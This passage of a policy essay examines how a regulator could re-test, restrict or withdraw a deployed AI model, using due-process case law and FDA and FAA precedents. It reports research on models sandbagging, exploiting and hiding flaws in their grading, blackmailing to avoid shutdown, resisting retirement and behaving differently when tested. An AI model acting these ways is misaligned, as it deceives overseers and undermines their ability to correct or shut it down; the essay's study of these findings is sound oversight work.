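A rule cannot rely on product names to identify a model version. GPT-4o, for example, kept its name through the update that OpenAI had to withdraw. Software engineers identify a file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents, which in practice changes if even one number in the file changes. A regulator could use a hash of the weights to confirm that the model on sale is the one that testers examined. The hash would not show whether a difference matters, since compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the hash but may barely affect behaviour. New agent software can transform what the model does without changing the hash, so the record also has to cover the filters, tools,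 settings and token limits.

A developer can treat every version as new without repeating every test. If the weights are identical, the developer can reuse old results for questions that the new evidence doesn't affect. If training has changed the weights, the developer should rerun at least a sample of the tests in each area of serious risk, because a correction in one area can have side effects in another. A large difference from the old results would be a reason to run the rest.

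### What "restored" could mean in a rule

For a deployed model, "restored" could mean that the developer has written a new safety justification for a named version and the regulator has accepted it. Requiring the regulator's acceptance follows section 4241, under which a hospital's certificate of recovery leads to a hearing and does not decide the matter. The justification should identify the weights and the set-up, and address the specific evidence that led to the re-evaluation. It should also report results from tests the developer did not use for training, and list the conditions under which the new reasoning would fail.

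Tern's developer would have two main ways to meet this standard. If the new test finds that the outside group was mistaken, the developer can return the March version to full sale unchanged, with new evidence and a justification that now includes the stronger software.

If the group was right, the developer can no longer argue that Tern lacks the ability. It could offer a version with trained refusals, a tested filter and intrusion features for vetted customers only, and argue that together these keep the risk acceptable. That argument is weaker because it depends on several safeguards continuing to work, so the regulator should ask for closer monitoring and an earlier review. If the March weights are public, the developer cannot claim to have dealt with the old version, even if it can justify the new one.

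The rule must also cover the old version when the developer still controls it. Companies that build products on a model often ask to stay on the version they know, because an update might break their products. An order that approves the repaired Tern should therefore set a date by which the developer must stop offering the March version in its old set-up.

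## Hearings in which the model cannot take part

An order to test, restrict or withdraw Tern takes something from its developer, and often from its customers too. A hearing lets the people affected respond before the authority acts, or soon afterwards. It makes the decision more accurate, because they often know facts that the official doesn't. It also shows them respect by giving them reasons and a chance to reply, even if the reply changes nothing.

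Neither purpose easily applies to Tern itself. Its statements would make the decision more accurate only if they were reliable, and a regulator could owe it respect only if it had interests of its own.

### The three factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

US courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person should get. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, got reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that he no longer seemed disabled. He wrote back disputing one point, and the agency ended his benefits. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

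The justices weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra procedure would reduce it.
3. The public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The Court had earlier required a full hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. Disability benefits are not based on need, and Eldridge would get back pay if he won later. His case also depended mainly on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing, and seldom on whether a witness was honest. Holding a hearing first in every case would also cost money and prolong payments to people no longer entitled to them.

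In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. The majority had looked only at the typical claimant, and a regulator could make the same mistake with Tern. Most customers could switch to another model, but a small company built entirely on Tern might not survive a long withdrawal.

### Testing needs less procedure than withdrawal

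All three factors favour a light procedure for an order to re-test Tern. The developer loses some money and staff time, but Tern stays on sale. Many of the models a regulator suspects will turn out to be safe, but a needless test does little harm, and delay leaves possible victims exposed. In the earlier example, the test cost 2, so a hearing that cost 1 would have to prevent half of all test orders to break even. A written notice and a few days to reply are enough. California's medical board gives doctors about the same before a competency examination.

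Withdrawal causes a much larger loss, 50 in the same example, and is often needless. After failing the 70% test, Tern would still have about an 82% chance of being safe. Suppose a hearing causes a loss of 1 and exposes one in 10 needless withdrawals, perhaps by showing that the testers had misread the transcripts. The hearing is worth holding because it would prevent a loss of about 4 on average, which is more than the 1 lost by holding it.

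The public interest affects when to hold the hearing. If Tern stayed on sale during the hearing, and a tenth of the harm happened in that time, the expected harm would be about 18, far more than the hearing would save. On these figures, the regulator should restrict or withdraw Tern first and hold the hearing straight afterwards. Eldridge also had to wait for a hearing until after his benefits were cut off, and would have waited more than a year for a final decision, but the government could repay him in full. A developer usually gets nothing for lost sales, so its hearing should come within weeks.

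### An AI developer that nobody heard

A federal court has already applied *Mathews* to orders against an AI company. In February and March 2026, the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic and should have heard Anthropic before acting.

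The government's main fear, set out in a four-page memo, was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this reasoning only during the lawsuit. It then showed, with unrebutted evidence, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The judge found that Anthropic could easily have corrected the misunderstanding if the government had asked.

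The judge held that the government must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on, and let the company reply at least in writing, unless the government shows a particular need for urgency. A general appeal to national security is not enough, but freezing a suspected terrorist group's money can be urgent because the group could move it.

The ruling does not bind other courts. It also concerned a damaged reputation and a lasting ban from government work, so it is more relevant to withdrawing Tern than to testing it. If a regulator had seen Tern fail a well-designed test and knew that intruders could already download the software, it would have the specific reason for urgency that the government lacked in Anthropic's case.

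### Speaking, giving evidence and having interests

The claim that a model cannot take part in a hearing combines three claims. The first, that it cannot produce statements, is false. Tern would answer a regulator's questions fluently and at any length. The second is that its answers are not reliable evidence about itself, and researchers can test this. The third, that it has no interest the law recognises, is currently true in the United States. The constitutional right to a hearing there belongs to persons, including companies like Anthropic, and the law treats a model as its developer's property. In a competence hearing, by contrast, the defendant supplies much of the evidence and has the most to lose.

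A model's testimony is useful only if the model knows something about itself that outsiders cannot learn more easily. Researchers disagree about what would show this. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe a model that correctly worked out its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They consider this a minimal case of introspection, but do not consider a model's account of how it wrote a creative piece to be one. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies a stricter test and finds that models judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it. The models seem to have inferred it from the text, as any reader could.

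### How well models predict their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, including tests of flattery, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. It then compared each prediction with what the model did. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model knew exactly which situations brought out more of a behaviour, and 0 would mean that its predictions were useless.

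| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
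| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A regulator who wanted to predict Tern's behaviour would therefore do better to look at other models' test results than to ask Tern. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted their own behaviour no better than smaller models did. Models also erred in their own favour, estimating their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than the rates they gave for AI agents in general.

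Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models questionnaires about habits typical of AI models, such as refusing too often and adding unwanted disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings. For caution, the correlation was slightly negative, although people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious. Only wordiness showed much of a correlation, at 0.40, and with so few models even that could be due to chance.

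A regulator might check Tern's answers by asking another model to judge them, but the two models could agree and both be wrong. Contreras also found that models' descriptions of how responsive and helpful they are had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

Models can also confess to things they have not learned to do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed to have four traits nobody had trained into it, including making up citations, in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. A confession from Tern would therefore need checking as much as a denial would.

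### Better witnesses

Some experiments find that models have real self-knowledge. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But the survey calls the evidence mixed. In other experiments, models used hints that researchers had planted in the questions but usually did not mention them in their written reasoning.

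Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-knowledge by adding the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. They often did so before writing anything that could have given it away, so some of their knowledge must have come from inside the model. But a detection rate of about 20% is not much use to a regulator, and these models are now old.

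Extra training can make a model disclose much more about itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave many copies of a model known habits, then trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe what they have learned. With the add-on, the largest model in one comparison correctly described habits the add-on had not been trained on 77% of the time, compared with under 10% without it. In a harder case, a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its own grading, and to hide this, disclosed 16 of 52 bad habits with the add-on and two without it, but never mentioned the aim behind them.

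The add-on also produces false alarms. It described something like sandbagging in 33% of its answers on two models that deliberately underperformed, but also in 15.8% of its answers on models with other hidden faults. If the chance that Tern was sandbagging were 3%, one such answer would raise it only to about 6%. That could justify rereading Tern's March transcripts, but not withdrawing Tern.

A more ambitious idea is to examine a model's internals to check whether its account of itself has the right cause. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for invented characters with hidden preferences. An early version chose well, but its account of those preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later version that chose slightly better, the correlation was 0.83, although nobody had trained the model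 to describe itself.

They then compared the parts of the model that mattered for choosing with the parts that mattered for describing. Across 32 pairs of models, the average overlap was 0.34 in those that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In principle, a regulator could use this check to decide whether to rely on a model's testimony at all. So far it works only in a narrow experiment, and it requires access to the model's weights.

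For now, a regulator should treat a statement from Tern like an anonymous tip and use it only if testers can check it. Tern's assurance that it is harmless is almost no evidence, because the developer can train Tern to say so.

### Interviews before retirement

Anthropic already interviews its models when it retires them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to ask each model about its development and use, record its preferences about future models, and keep its weights for at least as long as the company exists. It does not promise to act on the preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

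Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a blog. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users. The company admits that its interviews with models are an imperfect way to learn their preferences, since the context and a model's trust in Anthropic can bias the answers.

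*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, which Fiora Starlight (2026) wrote for the research group Anima Labs, reports that older Claude models express strong aversion to their own retirement and newer ones much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic. Training could also have changed what the models say without changing what they want, and interviews with them cannot show which explanation is right.

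These interviews would fail the *Mathews* standard if they were treated as hearings. The standard requires a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", but Anthropic conducts the interviews itself, after it has decided to retire the model. Anthropic does not present them as hearings, though, and its promise to keep the weights would be useful after any withdrawal, because a regulator that had made a mistake could let the company redeploy the same model.

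Notice of a pending order should go to the developer and not to Tern, partly for a practical reason. Some older Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, so Tern might also behave differently if it knew that a bad result would end its deployment.

AI companies disagree about whether a model could have interests. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models, meaning whether they matter for their own sake. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), denies in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that AIs feel, suffer or have preferences of their own. He thinks consciousness probably requires a living body, and he dismisses Claude's remarks about its own status because Anthropic trained it on a document that raises the question. CNA's *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness* reports that he also worries that teaching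 Claude it might deserve welfare would make it harder to turn off. The experiments on self-description support his doubts about such remarks as evidence, but they cannot show that models lack interests, since a being could have interests and still describe itself inaccurately. The procedure stays as it is if Suleyman is right, but if the law recognised models' interests, a regulator would have to weigh Tern's under the first *Mathews* factor and appoint someone independent of the developer to speak for it. The regulator still would not have to trust Tern's testimony any more than before, or let Tern's interests outweigh the safety of the people at risk.

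### Who should be heard

The developer has the most obvious claim to a hearing, because it would lose sales and reputation. It also has the records that could expose a mistake in the test.

Businesses that have built products on Tern may lose more, relative to their size. In an ordinary retirement, customers get instructions to move to a replacement, as in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, but a sudden withdrawal could leave them no time. These businesses also know how people use their products. A company that uses Tern only to summarise insurance claims could show that banning Tern's intrusion features would be enough, and that the company could work without them.

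Individual users each have less at stake, but there may be millions of them. A regulator cannot hear each one, but it can invite written comments and ask what would happen to people with no good substitute, such as the patients of a rural clinic that relies on AI. Researchers also have a stake. If Tern were withdrawn completely, the outside group could not check the developer's repair, so a withdrawal order should let testers keep their access.

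The people at risk have the most to lose, but they are the least likely to attend. A hospital, for example, doesn't know that an intruder will enter its network next month. Under *Mathews*, their interests would count only as part of the public interest, and the regulator has to speak for them. The regulator should also accept evidence from groups that represent likely targets, such as hospitals and banks, because these groups know how their members' networks differ from the ones in the test.

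Notice must also reach anyone who runs a copy of Tern that the developer cannot control. Anthropic could not have shut down the military's copies of Claude, so an order addressed only to Anthropic would not have stopped them.

### A workable procedure

In the welfare case that the justices distinguished from Eldridge's, the Court required notice with reasons, a chance to question witnesses and argue in person, a lawyer if the person wanted one, an impartial decision-maker, a decision based only on the evidence at the hearing, and written reasons for the decision. These protections are roughly right for a final withdrawal but far too much for a test. The time limits below are suggestions.

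| Step | Order to re-test | Order to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A short statement of the doubt and the facts behind it | The full case, sent to the developer and its business customers |
| Disclosure | The outside report, its method and its settings | Also the new test's results, transcripts and logs |
| Reply | In writing, within three business days | In writing, within 10 business days, then a short hearing |
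| Decision-maker | The regulator's own staff | Someone who neither ordered nor ran the test |
| If the danger is urgent | Start the test and take the reply afterwards | Restrict or withdraw first, and hear the developer within 10 business days |
| Appeal | Does not delay the test | To a court, with the restriction in force unless the court lifts it |

Most of the argument about withdrawing Tern would concern scores, settings and logs. Like Eldridge's medical reports, these are easier to explain in writing than aloud. The hearing should concentrate on matters that depend on a person's honesty or judgement, such as whether the developer's testers got better results in March than they published. The developer should be able to question the outside group there, and the regulator should be able to question the developer's staff.

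The order against Anthropic shows why the decision-maker should be independent. Three days before the designation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company with it at a meeting about its contract terms. An official outside that dispute might have noticed that the record contained no evidence of how Anthropic could disable Claude. Emergency orders also need independent review afterwards, even when the law lets a regulator act first, as in the original FRONTIER Act.

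Secrecy is the hardest part to get right, because the evidence against Tern includes instructions for breaking into networks. The developer needs the full instructions to answer the case and repair the model, while business customers and the public need only a summary of what Tern can do. If an employee's warning led to the test, the regulator should withhold the employee's name unless the case depends on that person's honesty. The regulator and the testers should keep the developer's trade secrets confidential.

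Some material, such as intelligence about who is already using Tern, may be too sensitive to show even to the developer. An independent expert with security clearance could read it and challenge it on the developer's behalf. The decision-maker should also ask for proof that secrecy is necessary. In Anthropic's case, the government defended its silence by citing a law that lets it limit disclosure, but later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

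## Re-testing drugs and aircraft already in use

Product law avoids two problems that arise with defendants and doctors, because a drug or an aircraft does not have to recover or be given a hearing. The regulator deals with the manufacturer and asks whether the design is safe. American law has one procedure for ordering new studies of drugs already on sale and another for correcting unsafe aircraft, and each would cover part of Tern's case.

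### When the FDA can order a new study

Since March 25, 2008, section 355(o)(3) of title 21 of the U.S. Code has let the FDA require a company to study a prescription drug again after approval. The FDA's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), a draft guide to the law, lists three permitted purposes: to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of one, or to look for an unexpected serious risk when the data indicate that there could be one. Serious risks include death, hospitalisation, lasting incapacity and birth defects.

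The FDA can require re-testing of a drug already on sale only after it becomes aware of "new safety information". This can come from a clinical trial, an adverse event report (a report of harm in someone who took the drug), a study after approval, peer-reviewed research, the FDA's own monitoring system, or other scientific data the agency considers appropriate. A new analysis of old data can count, and so can information about chemically related drugs. The FDA can require re-testing even if the company has broken no rule and does not agree to it.

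An AI law with the same list would cover both the September report on Tern and a developer that rereads its March transcripts and finds a mistake. Its version of the provision on related drugs would let a regulator act on a rival's result, one of the hard cases discussed earlier.

The FDA must also consider weaker tools first. Before it requires a study, it must find that adverse event reports and its monitoring system will not be enough. Before it requires a clinical trial, in which researchers decide who gets the drug, it must find that a study will not be enough.

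| Tool | What it involves | Main weakness | Nearest equivalent for Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | Patients, doctors and companies report suspected harm | Many cases go unreported, and nobody counts how many people took the drug | Reports of misuse |
| Monitoring system | The FDA runs ready-made searches of electronic health data | The data may lack the right patients, outcomes or follow-up | Searches of usage records |
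| Study | Researchers observe patients, or test the drug on animals or in a laboratory | Patients who take the drug may differ from others in ways that affect the result | A quick attempt to reproduce the outside group's result |
| Clinical trial | Researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others | It is slow and expensive, and may expose patients to harm | A full re-evaluation with a control |

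The FDA doesn't have to wait for one tool to fail before using another. For example, animal studies may be the only way to find out whether a drug causes cancer, so the agency can require them straight away. A regulator could similarly decide that Tern's usage records from before September cannot show what the model does with software that customers did not yet have.

Using the tools in this order makes sense for drugs because a trial can take years and put patients at risk. Tern is easy to test, so a light first check of outside reports is enough.

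Once the FDA decides it needs a study, it sends the company a brief explanation and discusses the design. The company proposes dates for the final plan, the end of the study and the report, and the FDA checks that they are realistic. The company can appeal. If it misses a date without good cause, it can face fines of up to $250,000 per violation, which can rise to $10 million in a single proceeding if the violation continues. It is also barred from shipping the drug across state lines while in violation. This ban is a much stronger threat than the fines, but a regulator may hesitate to use it when patients depend on the drug.

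### A warning about asthma drugs

Long-acting beta agonists (LABAs) are asthma drugs that keep the muscles around the airways relaxed. Many patients take them with an inhaled steroid, which treats inflammation in the lungs. According to Respiratory Therapy, a 2003 warning followed hospitalisations, intubations and deaths linked to LABAs, but those patients were probably not also taking a steroid. MDedge's *FDA Demands Tougher Labeling For Long-Acting Beta-Agonists* reports that a 2008 FDA analysis of pooled earlier trials linked LABAs to more hospitalisations and deaths whether or not patients also took a steroid.

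The FDA considered narrowing the approved uses of long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs), which are used to treat asthma (Humble, *Long-Acting Beta-Agonist (LABA) Use in Asthma Is Focus of FDA's Concern*, 2010). It left them on sale in 2010 with tougher labels and a risk management plan. Its advisers voted for randomised trials that year, according to BioCentury's *FDA requiring LABA safety trials* (2011).

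On April 15, 2011, the FDA ordered the manufacturers of long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) for asthma to run five trials (FDA, 2011). Four would each have 11,700 patients aged 12 or over, and the fifth would have 6,200 children. The trials would compare a LABA plus a steroid with a steroid alone for six months, and count asthma-related deaths, intubations and hospitalisations.

*Update on the Safety of Long Acting Beta Agonists (LABA)*, by the FDA's Robert Lim, reports that the agency received results from three trials in January and May 2016, well before the June 2017 deadline, and from a fourth in September 2017. The fifth trial ended early because Novartis withdrew its drug, Foradil, from the American market.

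On December 20, 2017, six years and eight months after the order, the FDA (2017) announced that adding a LABA to a steroid did not significantly increase the risk. In the three trials of adults and adolescents, 116 of 17,537 patients on the combination had a serious event, compared with 105 of 17,552 on the steroid alone. The FDA removed its most prominent warning from the combined products but kept it on LABAs sold alone.

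The result is reassuring but does not rule out a small increase in risk. The 95% range runs from a 15% reduction to a 44% increase, which would mean about 2.6 more serious events per 1,000 patients over six months. The trials had to be very large because these events were so rare. Each of the three had more than 11,000 patients, but only 67 to 83 of them had serious events.

The FDA reached different conclusions about the same kind of drug depending on what patients took with it. A regulator could likewise clear Tern in one product but restrict it in another. A warning label would be a poor interim measure for Tern, though. Doctors read drug warnings because they want to avoid harm, but a public warning that Tern is good at breaking into networks would advertise it to intruders.

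### How often companies finish the studies

The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* counts 1,636 required studies open on September 30, 2024, including studies in children and trials to confirm that a drug works. About 30% were off schedule. Of the 885 safety studies under section 355(o)(3), 218 (about 25%) were off schedule. The other 667 were officially on schedule, but half of them had not started because their start dates had not yet passed.

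Older requirements give a better idea of what eventually happens. Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024 and were late with 24%. The FDA had released them from another 20%, for reasons such as the study no longer being feasible or useful.

The results look much more favourable in a July 2026 study by Maximilian Siebert and colleagues. It covers 88 trials that companies were required to run, or agreed to run, when the FDA approved their drugs between 2016 and 2023. Companies had completed 76 of them (86%) by the end of 2023, according to *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Of the completed trials, companies published results from 75% of those testing safety and 94% of those testing how well a drug works.

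The two sources measure different things. The FDA's figures include animal, laboratory and database studies, and the agency counts a study as fulfilled only after confirming this to the company in writing. Siebert and colleagues counted only trials and looked at whether companies had completed them.

*A descriptive analysis of postmarketing requirement studies and clinical trials* (Choi, Etchey and colleagues, 2024) found that of 1,079 safety requirements the FDA issued from 2013 to 2019, only 27% were issued after the drug was approved. The median time from requirement to results was 690 days for completed trials and 483 days for other completed studies. Typical times are probably longer, since 59% of the requirements were still open. The finished work was often useful, as 53% of fulfilled requirements led to a change in the drug's label. Neither source separates out orders that followed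 new evidence, which is the kind Tern would need.

Companies often miss the deadlines for the pediatric studies that the FDA requires under a different law. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* examined 222 such studies that were due by the end of 2024. Companies finished only 24% by the original deadline, and more than half of the studies got extensions, which averaged 2.9 years.

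It is also unclear whether the 2007 law that created the FDA's power has led to faster action on dangerous drugs. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues compared 164 drugs approved before the law took effect with 396 approved afterwards in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, and found no statistically significant difference in the time to the FDA's first safety action. But the estimate was so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from an 85% shorter wait to a 7% longer one. The law also changed other things, including how the FDA monitors drugs.

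An AI regulator should therefore expect delays even when it has the power to order a test. It could copy the FDA's practice of judging most studies against their original dates, so that a company cannot hide a delay by changing the schedule. It should also report separately how many tests have not begun.

### When the FAA issues an airworthiness directive

An airworthiness directive is a binding order to everyone who operates a particular type of aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance. Under section 39.5 of eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues one when it finds that one product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design.

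The process often starts with the manufacturer, which must notify the FAA when it learns of a defect. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* explains that the manufacturer must also develop a design change to correct the unsafe condition and include it in future production. Operators must then carry out the inspections and repairs listed in the directive and observe its limits. An operator that does not comply commits a new violation with every flight.

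Anyone may propose another way to correct the problem identified in a directive, or a different deadline, but can use it only with the FAA's approval. The FAA can also permit a flight to a repair facility. A directive still applies if the owner has modified the aircraft, unless the FAA approves an alternative. The original FRONTIER Act would similarly extend its suspension orders to modified models.

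To issue a directive, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists, which takes more than a reasonable suspicion. The September report alone would probably not justify such a finding about Tern. Section 44709, which also covers the re-examination of pilots, gives the FAA a separate power to reinspect an aircraft at any time.

### One JetBlue flight and 6,000 aircraft

On October 30, 2025, the nose of an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 dropped without any command from the pilots, and the autopilot stayed on throughout. The plane diverted to Tampa with 15 reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

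The investigation found that intense solar radiation might have corrupted data in a computer that helps control the plane's pitch and roll. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, attributes this vulnerability to a software update. In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators (control surfaces on the tail) enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*.

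On November 28, 29 days after the flight, Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate precautions. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA issued one too. The orders affected around 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service worldwide. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that airlines had to make the correction to each aircraft before its first flight on November 30 or ground it.

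Most aircraft needed only a few hours of work because airlines could restore an earlier version of the software, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Airbus A320 Software Rollback Accelerates After Solar-Radiation Risk Identified*. Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it, according to Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. EASA later consulted the public on a replacement directive, which it issued in 2026 with clarifications and other ways to comply.

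The urgent part took two days, but the aircraft had stayed in service for 29 days before that. A shorter investigation would have reduced the risk further, although a hasty one might have identified the wrong component. Restoring the earlier software worked because an update had caused the fault, unlike in Tern's case.

### One design in many copies

Regulators acted after a single A320 dropped its nose. This is sensible when thousands of aircraft share a design, because even a rare fault will soon recur. For example, if 6,000 aircraft each fly five times a day, a fault that occurs once in a million flights will appear about every 33 days.

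The same reasoning applies even better to a model. Aircraft of one design can differ in wear, repairs and parts, so when one has a fault, the FAA has to judge whether others are likely to have it. Copies of Tern have identical weights, so testers need to examine only one. Customers' set-ups do differ, so an order about Tern should list the set-ups it covers and require customers to check whether theirs is among them.

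Product law also requires the manufacturer to develop the correction and the operator to apply it. Tern's developer can do both for customers who use the model on its computers, probably within hours. A company that runs its own copy would have to install the correction itself, as an airline does.

Reassessing a product is separate from recalling it in drug and aviation law, as it is under the EU's Code of Practice. The FDA can require a study without restricting the drug, and later change the label. An airworthiness directive can require an inspection, a limit on use or a repair.

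### Where models differ from drugs and aircraft

The FDA approves a drug for use under the conditions on its label, but Tern has no such defined use. Drug law also counts harm from overdose and abuse as adverse events. The person harmed is usually the one who took the drug, while Tern's victims would be people who had never used it.

Drug regulators also have agreed-upon ways to measure harm. In the asthma trials, a committee that did not know which treatment each patient was taking decided whether each death, intubation or hospitalisation was related to asthma. Computer intrusions are much harder to trace to an AI model.

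Drug companies must send reports of harm to the FDA, while many AI incident rules apply only to very serious harm. But the FDA's database of adverse events doesn't show how many people took a drug, so the agency can't use it to calculate how often harm occurs. A developer that runs Tern on its own computers knows how many times people have used it, so it could calculate a rate for any problem visible in its records, such as deleted files, though not for an intrusion that happens elsewhere.

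A bigger difference is how long the products stay in use. Drugs can stay on sale almost unchanged for decades, so a test result is still useful after six years, but a model may be obsolete within a year. On the earlier figures for the 70% test, testing is never the best choice if more than about 76% of the harm happens before the result arrives. If Tern is on sale for a year and the harm is spread evenly over that time, the test would have to finish within about nine months, unless the regulator restricted Tern in the meantime. The median completed drug trial in Choi and colleagues' figures took almost two years. A model test can be much faster because it doesn't have to follow patients for six months.

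The Foradil trial also shows that a test can end without an answer when the product leaves the market. An order to test Tern should therefore also apply to any successor whose safety justification relies on the same reasoning. Otherwise, the developer could avoid the test by retiring Tern.

Finally, drugs and aircraft do not react to being tested. The asthma trials were double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which treatment, because people who know may behave or report symptoms differently. The drug itself works the same way inside a trial as outside it. Tern, however, may behave differently if it detects a test, and testers cannot yet reliably disguise one.
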